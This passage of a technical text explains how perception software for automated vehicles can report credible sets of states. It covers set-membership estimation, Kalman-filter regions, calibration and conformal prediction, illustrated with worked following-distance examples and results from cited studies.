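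When the intersection is empty, the software needs another set to give the planner. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026) describes one solution, in a system that estimates the cognitive state of the person in the driver's seat from self-reports and from when that person relies on the automation. When an observation contradicts the estimate, the system switches to a larger set and retrains its model. Its guarantee assumes that the training data captured all of that person's characteristic behaviour. For the lead car, the software could report every speed from 27.2 to 38 m/s until further readings resolve the conflict. This range contains the true speed if either the prediction or the radar is right.

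When a state includes several quantities, measuring one can narrow down another. Suppose the gap to the lead car is 109 to 111 m, the lead car's speed is 28 to 32 m/s, and the ego vehicle drives at exactly 30 m/s. If both cars hold their speed for a second, the gap changes by between −2 m and +2 m. A sensor that measures only distance then gives a gap of 112 to 113 m. This measurement alone allows any speed, so on a graph of gap against speed it is a strip. But the gap was at most 111 m a second earlier, so it has grown by at least 1 m, and the lead car must be doing at least 31 m/s. Its speed is now known to within a range of 1 m/s instead of 4 m/s.

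The remaining states form a triangle on the graph, with corners at 112 m and 31 m/s, 112 m and 32 m/s, and 113 m and 32 m/s. A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it cannot match a triangle, but the software can enclose the triangle in a rectangle. The rectangle has twice the area and includes states that the data rule out. Enlarging the set this way is safe because it can only add states. *Shared Situational Awareness with V2X Communication and Set-membership Estimation* (2023), which combines sets from several vehicles and roadside units, also uses a set slightly larger than the exact intersection.

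More flexible shapes include less unnecessary space. Constrained zonotopes add equations that cut corners off, so they can represent the triangle exactly. In *Data-Driven Set-Based Estimation using Matrix Zonotopes with Set Containment Guarantees* (2021), they gave smaller sets but took more computation. *Shared Situational Awareness Using Hybrid Zonotopes with Confidence Metric* (2025) uses hybrid zonotopes, which add on/off variables. A hybrid zonotope can consist of several separate pieces, so it can leave out the speeds between those of a parked car and a moving one.

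Ellipsoids need an enclosing step even for the prediction. Hekler, Lyons and colleagues, in *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Considering Stochastic and Systematic Uncertainties*, give the formula. If matrices $X_1$ and $X_2$ describe the shapes of two ellipsoids, then an ellipsoid with the matrix

$$X = \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{p}\right) X_1 + (1 + p)\, X_2, \qquad p = \sqrt{\frac{\text{trace}\, X_1}{\text{trace}\, X_2}}$$

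contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other. The trace is the sum of the squared half-lengths of the axes, and this value of *p* makes it as small as the formula allows. Suppose a car's position is uncertain by 2 m along the road and 0.5 m across it, and it may since have moved by up to 1 m in any direction beyond what the model predicts. The exact result extends 3 m along the road and 1.5 m across. The enclosing ellipse extends 3.03 m and 1.70 m, so it adds 20 cm on each side of the car.

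Set-membership estimation suits errors that don't average out. *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers* (2025) uses such an estimator in a vehicle's controller and notes that the noise need not be Gaussian or have a mean of zero. A radar that always reads 1.5 m/s too high therefore won't cause the estimator to exclude the true speed if the assumed error limit is 2 m/s.

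The assumption that errors are bounded fits neural networks much less well. A radar's error may have a limit that follows from its design, but nothing prevents a network from placing a car ten metres from its true position or overlooking it. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) call bounded noise an impractical assumption for learned perception, because such software can fail catastrophically in new surroundings. Engineers could choose a limit that covers the worst error they have seen, but the sets would then be very wide and a later error might still exceed it.

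### Regions from a probability distribution

Most tracking software already computes how uncertain its estimates are. A Kalman filter, the standard method, represents the state as a Gaussian distribution. Like set-membership estimation, it alternates between predicting and measuring, but it combines the two estimates by taking a weighted average instead of intersecting two sets. The estimate with the smaller variance gets more weight. If the prediction is 29.5 m/s and the radar reads 30.5 m/s, each with a variance of 2, the result is 30 m/s with a variance of 1, or a standard deviation of 1 m/s.

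A credible region is any region that contains the desired share of the probability. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the usual choices are

$$\mu \pm \sigma \;\; (68\%) \qquad\qquad \mu \pm 1.96\,\sigma \;\; (95\%)$$

For the lead car, these are the earlier intervals of 29 to 31 m/s and, rounded outwards, 28 to 32 m/s. The multipliers grow with the number of quantities. For a position in two dimensions, an ellipse that extends two standard deviations from the centre contains only 86% of the probability, and it must extend 2.45 standard deviations to contain 95%. Software that uses "two sigma" for everything therefore misses the true position almost three times as often as it claims.

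A standard Kalman filter averages the prediction and the measurement, which hides conflicts that intersecting sets would expose. Suppose the prediction is again 29.5 m/s but the radar reads 36 m/s. The filter's estimate is 32.75 m/s, still with a variance of 1, because the variance doesn't depend on the reading. The 95% interval is about 30.75 to 34.75 m/s, which contains neither the prediction nor the measurement. If the lead car is actually travelling at 29.5 m/s, the ego vehicle keeps almost 5 m less than the required distance. Engineers therefore add a separate test that rejects readings too far from the prediction. Here the two differ by 3.25 standard deviations, so a limit of three would reject the reading.

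The filter also assumes that errors are independent from one reading to the next. If the lead car holds a steady speed, a hundred independent readings with a standard deviation of 1 m/s reduce the uncertainty to 0.1 m/s. More readings don't reduce a constant bias, but the filter can try to estimate it along with the speed. Hekler and colleagues tested this approach on miniature walking robots that had to follow a wall at a distance of 5 cm. The filter adapted too slowly when the bias changed abruptly, and some robots came very close to the wall or hit it. Robots whose controller treated the bias as bounded kept their distance from the wall.

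Neural networks can supply a distribution in several ways. One is an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks. If each network gives a mean and a variance, the total variance is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means. Suppose five networks estimate the lead car's speed at 29, 29.5, 30, 30.5 and 31 m/s, each with a variance of 0.5. Their means also have a variance of 0.5, so the total is 1 and the 95% interval is again 28 to 32 m/s. Another way is a Bayesian neural network, which has a distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. The software runs it several times with different weights and measures how far the answers spread.

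Running several networks, or one network several times, is slow for a moving vehicle. A single network trained to output a variance along with each value needs less computation. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti et al., 2026) uses a detector trained this way. The detector's variance reflects aleatoric uncertainty, from causes such as distance or poor image quality, but not epistemic uncertainty, which an ensemble can reveal.

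To form a 95% set for an object's class, the software can add labels, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities total at least 95%. If it gives 70% to "pedestrian", 20% to "cyclist", 6% to "other" and 4% to "vehicle", the set contains the first three labels, which total 96%.

### Measuring calibration

All of these regions depend on the distribution being right. Software is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 95% of its 95% intervals contain the truth. Suppose the filter reports a standard deviation of 1 m/s, but the standard deviation of its errors is 1.5 m/s. The interval from 28 to 32 m/s then contains the true speed only about 82% of the time.

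To measure calibration, engineers use drives that were not in the training data and for which they know the true values, perhaps from a more accurate sensor. They count how often the 95% intervals contain the true value, and do the same for other levels, such as 50% and 80%. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the stated one, and calibrated software produces a diagonal line.

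For classes, they sort the labels into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of labels that are correct. The expected calibration error combines the differences into one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\, \left|\, \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \,\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of labels in group *b* and *N* is the total. If 600 labels have an average confidence of 95% and 90% are correct, and another 400 have an average confidence of 70% and 68% are correct, the error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 percentage points. A low error doesn't make the confidences informative. Software that assigns 80% confidence to every label and is right 80% of the time has an error of zero, but its confidences can't be used to identify which labels are more likely to be wrong.

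Engineers can often repair miscalibrated software afterwards. The simplest repair for the filter is to multiply every standard deviation by 1.5. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any rule in which the corrected uncertainty never falls as the stated uncertainty rises. Ries and colleagues use a version that first divides the errors by the size of each object's box, so that large objects don't dominate the correction. These repairs carry no guarantee of their own, and they can fit the data used to make them better than they fit new data.

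### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a set with a guaranteed average coverage. It needs no limit on the errors, and it works whatever distribution they have. It treats the perception software as a black box, so the software can be a filter, a neural network or anything else. The procedure for the lead car's speed is as follows:

1. Collect *n* calibration cases that played no part in training the software and for which the true speed is known.
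2. Compute a score for each case that is larger the worse the software did. The simplest score is the size of the error, $|\text{estimated speed} - \text{true speed}|$.
3. Sort the scores and take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$-th smallest. Call it *q*. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
4. For each new estimate, report every speed within *q* of it.

With 999 calibration cases and a miss rate of 5%, *q* is the 950th smallest error, because (999 + 1) × 0.95 = 950. If that error is 2 m/s and the software now estimates 30 m/s, the credible set is 28 to 32 m/s.

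The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, define as being equally likely to appear in any ordering. This is a weaker condition than independence. Imagine adding the error on the new case, which nobody knows yet, to the 999 known ones. If every ordering of the 1,000 errors is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It therefore has a probability of 950/1,000 of being among the smallest 950. In exactly those cases it is no larger than *q*, and the true speed lies within the reported interval. (This assumes that no two errors are equal. Ties can only raise the coverage.)

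The argument doesn't depend on how large the errors are or how they are distributed. A few enormous errors would only occupy the last places in the ranking. The "+1" in the formula stands for the new case and matters most when there are few calibration cases. With 19 cases and a miss rate of 5%, *q* is the largest error. With 18 cases, the formula gives rank 19, but there is no 19th error, so the interval has to be infinite. A much smaller miss rate needs correspondingly more data. Without ties, the coverage exceeds 1 − ε by at most 1/(*n* + 1), so the intervals are not needlessly wide on average.

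A score based on the error alone gives intervals of the same width in sunshine and in heavy rain, so on a particular day they may still be too wide or too narrow. If the software also estimates its own standard deviation σ, the score can be the error divided by σ, and the interval becomes the estimate plus or minus *q* × σ. Suppose *q*, the 950th smallest ratio, is 2.1. When σ is 0.5 m/s, the interval is 30 ± 1.05 m/s and the required distance is 106.6 m. When σ is 2 m/s, the interval is 30 ± 4.2 m/s and the required distance is 117.4 m. The average coverage is 95% even if σ is badly calibrated. For example, if the software understates every σ by half, all the ratios double and so does *q*, which leaves *q* × σ unchanged. However, σ still has to separate easy cases from hard ones well.

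Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemically Aware Predictive Visuomotor Control*, learned this kind of width from ambiguous images. They simulated a car in a parking lot under an overhead camera and covered part of the image with a black rectangle. An existing vision network turned each image into a few numbers related to the car's position. They then fitted a smooth function of the car's state, keeping it as low as possible while still above nearly all the errors in the training data. This bound was wide where the rectangle hid the car and narrow where the car was visible.

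On 500 separate test points, the bound covered the error in 98.8% of cases. This measured coverage carries no conformal guarantee, because the fit penalizes errors above the bound but still permits some. A conformal step would be easy to add. For a miss rate of 5%, *q* would be the 476th smallest of the 500 ratios of error to bound. Since 494 of those ratios were at most 1, *q* would also be at most 1, so the learned bound is already at least as wide as a 95% conformal set.

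### Boxes and poses

Detectors mark an object in a camera image with a rectangle, the bounding box, so a credible set has to cover four coordinates at once. Ries and colleagues apply conformal prediction to each coordinate separately. As with the twenty attributes earlier, the miss rates add up in the worst case, so each coordinate can have a miss rate of at most ε/4 to keep the total within ε.

The test used three driving datasets, KITTI, BDD and CODA, with between about 1,600 and 37,000 detected objects each. Each dataset was split at random 100 times, with 80% used for calibration and 20% for testing. In the main experiment each coordinate was allowed a miss rate of 10%, which guarantees only 60% coverage for the whole box. The measured coverage was 69% to 75%. It was higher than guaranteed, probably because errors in the four coordinates tend to occur together, and adding up the miss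 rates counts those cases several times.

To measure how tight the sets were, they divided the area where the true and enlarged boxes overlap by the area of their union. With one fixed width for all objects, this ratio averaged 75% on KITTI but only 43% on BDD. Dividing the errors by the detector's own σ raised it to about 80% and 46%, but lowered coverage by two or three percentage points. Recalibrating σ added little to the improvement from using the raw σ. At 46%, the enlarged box is typically more than twice as big as the true one, even though the guaranteed confidence is only 60%. Guaranteeing 95% in the same way would require a miss rate of 1.25% for each coordinate and even wider boxes.

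A single score can also combine the four coordinates, so their miss rates don't have to be added up. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest of the four errors divided by a predicted width. A small neural network predicts the width from 13 features of the detection, including the detector's confidence and the size, shape and position of the box. Compared with a fixed width, this method reduced the average interval for one of the tested detectors from 59.8 to 28.8 pixels on the driving dataset BDD100K and from 100 to 53.8 on Cityscapes. Coverage was 89.6% and 88.7%, just under the target of 90%.

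The average combines different results for small and large objects. Kumar and colleagues trained the network to aim for 90% coverage on small objects and 85% on large ones, and it reached 94.2% and 84.7%, respectively. They describe this as giving more protection where the risk is greatest. On a road, however, an object that looks large in the image is usually close, so the vehicle has less time to correct a mistake.

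The distance rule also needs distances in metres, not image coordinates. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a car 1.5 m tall and 110 m away is 27 pixels tall. An error of one pixel in this height changes the estimated distance by about 4 m. The intervals that Kumar and colleagues report for small objects average 14.7 pixels, which would leave the distance uncertain by tens of metres. A designer who wants a credible set for the planner should therefore use a detector that outputs positions in metres and measure its errors in metres.

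A pose consists of a position and an orientation, whose errors have different units. A single score can combine them, for example by taking the larger of the position error divided by 1 m and the heading error divided by 10°. If *q* is 0.8, the set contains every pose within 0.8 m and 8° of the estimate. The score determines the shape of the set. Marques and Berenson explain that straight-line distance produces a ball, while dividing the error in each direction by the spread of a Gaussian in that direction produces an ellipsoid.

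A poorly chosen score can make a valid set too large to be useful. Suppose a detector confuses the front of a parked car with its back so often that more than 5% of its heading errors are close to 180°. A 95% set that uses the heading error as its score then includes almost every direction. If the score instead measures the angle to the nearer end of the car's long axis, the set consists of two narrow ranges, one for each way the car could be facing, and the planner can prepare for the car to pull out either way.

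### Classes, masks and maps

For classes, a simple score is 1 minus the probability the software gave to the correct label. If *q* is 0.9, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 10%, which in the earlier example leaves "pedestrian" and "cyclist". Another score adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the correct one. This adapts better to hard images but can produce large sets, so a variant penalises labels far down the ranking.

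Ries and colleagues compared the last two on KITTI with a target miss rate of 1%. The plain sum averaged 3.46 classes per object, and the version with the penalty averaged 1.77. Both produced sets that contained the correct class more than 99.8% of the time. But the detector's first choice was correct in over 99% of cases, so single-label sets would have met the target.

Ries and colleagues then calibrated the boxes for each class separately and sized each box by the widest interval among the classes in the set. The guarantee for class and box together is the product of the two confidences, 0.99 × 0.6 or about 59%, provided that the two kinds of error are unrelated or tend to occur together. They consider this a safe assumption, since distance and poor images make both worse. The measured box coverage was 76% to 77%.

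Kumar and colleagues also tested learned scores for classes on five collections of photographs unrelated to driving. Their sets were smaller than with the standard scores, but coverage was below the 90% target on all five collections, and only 88.0% on one. A change to the procedure may partly explain the low coverage. Instead of using only the score at the required rank, they average it with the three scores just below it and the one just above. This tends to lower *q*, and the argument from ranks no longer applies exactly.

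Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes, and its equivalent of a credible set is an enlarged mask. The software can mark every pixel whose probability of being a hazard exceeds a threshold, so a lower threshold marks more pixels. For each calibration image, engineers find the highest threshold at which the mask still contains the whole hazard. They sort these thresholds and choose one low enough for all but a share ε of the images. They could instead limit the average share of hazard pixels that the mask misses, but this guarantee is weaker because a mask that misses 5% of the hazard pixels may miss a whole child.

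*Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception* (Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu, 2026) presents COPPOL, a method that calibrates hazard masks and feeds them to a planner trained by trial and error. On two benchmarks made from satellite data, COPPOL detected up to six times as much of the hazardous area as the comparison methods and reduced hazardous violations during navigation by up to about half. These are the best cases, and an overhead view of terrain has little of the movement and clutter of a street.

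A map built during a drive is harder to cover, because the software updates it continually and every part has to be right. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated robot that crosses a 70 m by 25 m area containing trees, a car, a truck and a person. The robot has to stay 4 m away from the person but only 0.5 m from trees. Its map divides the ground into cells and gives each cell a probability for every class.

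They gave each environment a single score because the cells within an environment resemble each other and don't count as separate cases, while the environments themselves are exchangeable. For each of 50 calibration environments, the score was the lowest probability that the map ever assigned to the true class of any observed cell, at any moment and on any route. They couldn't check every possible route, so they used ten random ones. In a new environment, each cell's set contains all classes whose probability is above a threshold computed from these scores.

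The table gives the share of 61 test environments in which every set was correct throughout the run. For comparison, sets were also built directly from the map's probabilities, by adding these until the total reached the desired level.

| Stated confidence | Conformal sets | Sets from the map's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93.4% | 58.3% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 41.7% |
| 85% | 86.9% | 35.0% |

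The conformal sets' coverage is close to the stated confidence, and with only 61 environments, the small shortfall in the first row could easily be due to chance. In one case, a person stood partly hidden behind trees. The map's probabilities gave the single label "tree", while the conformal set was "tree, person or free space", so the robot kept its distance.

Sundarsingh and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last column to probabilities that don't represent true frequencies. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the sets in that column, which aim to be correct with 95% probability in each cell, whereas the test requires every observed cell to be correct at every step. Even perfectly calibrated probabilities would not guarantee that. The experiment therefore shows both the benefit of calibrating for the whole run and the harm of trusting the map's probabilities.

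### Choosing and combining the methods

| | Bounded errors | Probability distribution | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | limits on sensor errors and movement | output of a filter, ensemble or Bayesian network | past errors on separate data with known truth |
| Assumption | no error ever exceeds its limit | the distribution is calibrated | past and new cases are exchangeable |
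| Confidence | 100% if the limits hold | any level | any level that the number of past errors allows |
| Lead car's speed in the examples | 29 to 32.2 m/s | 28 to 32 m/s | 28 to 32 m/s |
| Sign of a false assumption | empty intersection | too few intervals contain the truth in tests | too few sets contain the truth in use |
| Best suited to | radar, lidar and map positions | noise that averages out | neural networks, including classes and masks |

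Bounded sets can be as small as probabilistic ones. *Data-Driven Set-Based Estimation* computed sets without using noise statistics and found them comparable in size to a Kalman filter's three-standard-deviation region. For a single Gaussian quantity, that region corresponds to 99.7% confidence.

Dixit and colleagues combine conformal prediction with the intersection of sets used in set-membership estimation. Their four-legged robot walks through rooms full of chairs, using an existing network that draws three-dimensional boxes around furniture. The score for each calibration room is the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes contain all the furniture in view from every sampled viewpoint. With a miss rate of 15%, every box was enlarged by 0.73 m on each side. On a road, that would take up nearly all the space on either side of a 2 m wide car centered in a 3.5 m lane.

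The robot reduces this by intersecting the enlarged boxes from successive viewpoints. The score covers all viewpoints in a room together, so in a room where the guarantee holds, every enlarged box contains the furniture, and so does their intersection. The robot can therefore intersect any number of views without lowering the confidence level. If each view had a separate 95% guarantee instead, intersecting ten of them could raise the miss rate to as much as 50%.

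They compared this with a version that averages over viewpoints when it calibrates, which enlarged the boxes by only 0.02 m. In 30 real arrangements of chairs, the robot with the larger boxes was safe in 90% of trials, above the guaranteed 85%. The robot with the smaller boxes mistook occupied space for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. The chairs stood still, but around moving traffic the software would have to enlarge each set between views, as in the prediction step of set-membership estimation. If a lead car's speed is known only to within 2 m/s, the uncertainty in its position grows by 0.2 m in each direction every tenth of a second.

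## What a stated confidence promises and when it fails

Suppose the perception system reports with 95% confidence that the lead car is travelling at 28 to 32 m/s. A passenger would probably take this to mean that there is a 95% probability that this car's speed is in that range at this moment. Conformal prediction provides a weaker guarantee, and no method can provide the stronger one without further assumptions.

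### Belief, average and the scene ahead

One can read the 95% as a degree of belief. Czarnecki and Salay use probability this way, to mean the credibility of a state given what is known about the perception setup. A Kalman filter's intervals fit this reading, because anyone who accepts the filter's assumptions should be 95% sure that the speed lies inside them. But that belief is unreliable if the assumptions are wrong. The filter in the earlier example understated its errors, and its 95% intervals contained the true speed only 82% of the time.

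One can also read it as a long-run average, so that 95% of all the intervals the system issues contain the truth. Statisticians call this marginal coverage, and it is what conformal prediction guarantees. The average runs over the scenes the vehicle meets and also over the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. In practice they calibrate once and install the same *q* in every car, so an unlucky calibration set affects the whole fleet. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the distribution of the coverage that a single calibration achieves:

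$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(n + 1 - l,\; l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\,\varepsilon \rfloor$$

With 999 calibration cases and a miss rate of 5%, coverage nearly always falls between 93.6% and 96.3%. With 19 cases it still averages 95%, but about one calibration in seven gives less than 90%. The spread shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, as *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes for several image datasets, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

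The passenger's reading is called conditional coverage. If *x* is what the sensors have recorded, it requires

$$P(S \text{ covers } s \mid x) \geq 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x$$

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) recounts the proof that, without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee its stated confidence for each individual scene only with intervals that are infinitely long on average. A camera image practically never recurs, so the calibration data contain no record of the software's error on a given scene and can't rule out that it fails there.

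Barber and colleagues then ask only for 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. A crude way to achieve this is to miss only 0.5% of all cases. Even if all the misses fall in one such group, its miss rate is at most 5%. For the lead car, with bell-shaped errors and a standard deviation of 1 m/s, 99.5% confidence means an interval of 30 ± 2.8 m/s and a following distance of 112.8 m instead of 110 m. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better if it has to protect every possible group of that size.

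### Night, children and other small groups

Intervals can achieve their stated coverage on average but fall well short of it in some conditions. Suppose a tenth of driving is at night, and the intervals contain the true speed 97.5% of the time by day but only 72.5% of the time at night. Overall coverage is then 0.9 × 97.5 + 0.1 × 72.5 = 95%, the stated level. Coverage can be even lower for smaller groups. If 2% of pedestrians are children, a system whose sets cover 97% of the adults and none of the children still achieves 95% overall.

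These figures are invented, but Kumar and colleagues found a milder version of the effect in their learned box widths, which had lower coverage for large objects than for small ones. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately in each group and reporting the worst. They also suggest measuring coverage by set size, since a system that is often wrong when its sets are narrow is overconfident.

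If the designers know which groups matter, they can calibrate each one separately so that the stated confidence holds in each. In the example above, with bell-shaped errors, this gives intervals of 30 ± 1.75 m/s by day and 30 ± 3.6 m/s at night. The required distances are then 109.1 m by day and 115.4 m at night, compared with 110 m at all hours for the single interval of ± 2 m/s.

The vehicle can tell whether it is night, but it can't tell for certain whether a pedestrian is a child, because perception has to infer that. For class labels, engineers can give each class its own threshold and include every label that passes. For a position, they can use the widest interval among the included classes, as Ries and colleagues did.

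Separate calibration needs enough data in each group. Among 999 pedestrians there would be about 20 children, and 95% confidence requires at least 19 cases, so the children's *q* would be the largest prediction error among them. Only about two of them would appear at night, too few for the formula to give a finite interval. The designers also have to think of the groups beforehand. Marques and Berenson automate this step for a related task, predicting how the vehicle itself will move. They use one part of the data to train a decision tree that sorts situations by how large the prediction errors tend to be, and another part to calibrate each branch. The guarantee then holds on average within each branch, but still not for an individual case.

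### Many objects and many frames

A planner relies on many sets at once, and in the worst case their miss rates add up, as they do for the attributes of a single object. If each of twenty objects has a set with a 1% miss rate, all twenty sets are guaranteed to be right in only 80% of frames. If the misses are independent, the figure is 81.8%. It rises further only if misses tend to coincide, reaching 99% when all twenty sets always fail together, but the vehicle is then wrong about all twenty objects in the remaining 1% of frames.

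Misses also accumulate over time. At ten frames a second, perception software processes 36,000 frames an hour. With a miss rate of 10⁻⁴ per frame, it will miss a single object that is always in view 3.6 times an hour on average.

The expected number of misses is the same whether or not they are related, but a long run of misses is much more dangerous than isolated ones. An isolated miss lasts a tenth of a second, during which the ego vehicle travels 3 m at 30 m/s. The software would have the same average if it made no error for ten hours and then missed 36 frames in a row. In those 3.6 seconds the ego vehicle travels 108 m, more than the following distance of 102.75 m.

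Such a run would practically never happen if misses were independent, but the cause of a miss often lasts longer than one frame. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) contrasts two reasons why a lidar might put an oncoming car in the wrong place. Raindrops interfere with each scan differently, so one can treat the errors they cause as independent, whereas a car whose surface reflects the laser badly will cause the same error in every scan.

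Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, explain why the length of a run of missed frames matters for braking. If the detector loses an obstacle for one frame, the vehicle may briefly stop braking and then make up for it by braking harder. After enough missed frames, even full braking comes too late. They therefore describe dangerous errors as patterns over time, such as the total time the detector misses an obstacle during an approach, in one stretch or several. A confidence per frame can't express such a pattern. One remedy is to calibrate on whole approaches, scoring each by its worst error, much as Sundarsingh and colleagues used one score for each environment. A miss rate of 10⁻⁴ then means one bad approach in 10,000.

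### How much evidence a small miss rate needs

Conformal prediction gives a finite interval only if the rank in its formula doesn't exceed the number of calibration cases *n*, which means that

$$n \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1$$

A miss rate of 10⁻⁴ therefore needs at least 9,999 calibration cases, and a miss rate of 10⁻⁹ needs almost exactly a billion.

Even a calibration set of the minimum size gives little assurance about a particular fleet. At that size, *q* is the largest error in the set. By the Beta formula, the fleet's actual miss rate then has a 37% chance of exceeding the target and a 13.5% chance of exceeding twice the target. Engineers need about 30,000 cases to be 95% sure that the actual rate is below 10⁻⁴.

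The cases also have to be separate encounters. A vehicle records 9,999 frames in under 17 minutes, but if it follows the same few cars throughout, it has only a few cases. If each new encounter takes a minute, a billion of them take 1,900 years of driving, or nearly two years for 1,000 cars driving continuously. Someone has to establish the true speed in every case.

Engineers can use assumptions in place of data. If the speed errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, a miss rate of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to 6.1 standard deviations and a following distance of 123.3 m. That is only 13 m more than the 110 m needed for 95% confidence, which allows one miss in twenty. The 123.3 m figure is probably too low, because it depends on the shape of the curve far beyond any error that the engineers have observed. It would not hold if the radar confused even one car in a million with a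 bridge.

### Redundant sensors

The usual reply is that no single sensor has to be that reliable. If a camera and a radar each have a miss rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and fail independently, both miss once in a billion cases, so about 32,000 calibration cases for each sensor are enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on this kind of argument when they call for at least two independent subsystems that can detect any object.

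With credible sets, the gain from a second sensor depends on how the software combines the two sets. Say the camera reports 27 to 31 m/s and the radar 29 to 33 m/s, each with 95% confidence. The software can keep only the overlap, 29 to 31 m/s, which requires a following distance of 106.4 m. But the overlap is wrong whenever either sensor is wrong, so it guarantees only 90% confidence. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) proves this for sets of class labels. Or the software can keep every speed that either sensor allows, 27 to 33 m/s. This requires 113.4 m and is wrong only if both sensors are wrong, which happens in 0.25% of cases if they fail independently. The designer can use a second sensor to shorten the following distance or to make the set more reliable, but improving one worsens the other.

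Independence is the weak point. The joint miss rate is really

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{camera misses}) \times P(\text{radar misses} \mid \text{camera misses})$$

If a camera and a radar each miss one case in 10,000 and their misses are independent, the probability that both miss the same case is 10⁻⁸. If the radar misses just 1% of the cases that the camera misses, the probability is 10⁻⁶, a hundred times higher. Many things can cause sensors to fail together. Heavy rain impairs both cameras and lidar, and two networks trained on the same labelled drives may both lack examples of an overturned lorry. Engineers can't confirm the 10⁻⁸ figure by testing each sensor separately. They would have to observe how often both fail together, which takes as much data as testing a single sensor with an equally low failure rate.

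### Decisions that tolerate misperception

In *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle and Hein instead accept that perception errors are orders of magnitude more frequent than the accidents society will tolerate, and reduce the share of errors that lead to a wrong decision. They focus on the guard condition, a logical test that must succeed before the vehicle begins a critical manoeuvre, such as swerving into the oncoming lane to avoid an obstacle.

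In the example, the perception software divides the area in front of the vehicle into 15 cells and classifies each one. Flat obstacles matter only if they cover at least six cells, because the vehicle can drive over or around smaller ones within its lane. The guard condition can therefore require anywhere from one to six cells to report an obstacle. All these versions give the same answer when perception is perfect, but they differ when it makes errors. The table assumes that each cell has a detection rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 20%, and that errors are independent across cells.

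| Reports required | False alarm on a clear road | Obstacle of six cells missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 0.0002% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 16.6% |

The best version depends on which error is dangerous. A false alarm could make the vehicle swerve for no reason, so the test for an obstacle in its own lane should require six reports. In the oncoming lane, the danger is missing an obstacle, so a single report should be enough to forbid the manoeuvre. Each cell misses an obstacle 15% of the time, but together they miss one only about twice in a million cases. With cells this noisy, however, this rule would also forbid the manoeuvre on almost every clear road. Fränzle and Hein treat the choice as an optimisation problem, in which a solver looks for the version that permits the manoeuvre most often while keeping the risk of the dangerous error below an accepted limit. They were still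 implementing the method and report no experiments.

The improvement depends on the cells erring independently. If the classifier can't detect a pedestrian in dark clothing, it misses her in every cell she occupies. In the extreme case, where all six cells always err together, a test that requires one report misses the obstacle in about 2% of cases instead of 0.0002%, and it would miss 15% without the false alarms from the other nine cells. Fränzle and Hein acknowledge that neighbouring cells will be related in practice and leave this to future work, though they expect similar effects. They also argue that the benefit grows exponentially with a finer grid. That seems doubtful, since smaller cells covering the same dark coat don't give the classifier new independent chances to detect it.

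The same general point holds for credible sets. Some misses are harmless, as when the lead car is faster than the upper end of its speed interval, so the miss rate ε is only an upper limit on the rate of dangerous misses, which is sometimes much lower.

### When conditions change

Conformal prediction assumes that the vehicle will meet the same mix of cases as in the calibration data. A first winter, a new city or a camera knocked slightly out of alignment breaks this assumption, and the guarantee no longer applies. In an example from Marques and Berenson, software must have driven on some ice before it can learn that icy roads make predictions less certain.

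The remedy depends on what has changed. If only the mixture of conditions has changed, for example because a fleet now drives more at night, engineers can give the night cases in the calibration data more weight. Gibbs and Candès (2021) point out in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* that this requires knowing accurately how the mixture has changed, and that the relation between images and true states must have stayed the same. If the conditions are new, a novelty detector can at least flag them. Czarnecki and Salay describe one that learns to compress and reconstruct the training images. It reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so the vehicle can slow down when that happens, but this comes with no guarantee.

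Gibbs and Candès propose to adjust the miss rate during use. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, replaces the fixed ε with a working value $\varepsilon_t$ and updates it after each prediction:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \gamma\,(\varepsilon - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the true value and 0 if it didn't, and γ controls how fast the working rate adjusts. With a target of 5% and their value of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate from 5% to 4.525%, so the next interval is wider. Each success raises it by 0.025 percentage points, so nineteen successes cancel one miss.

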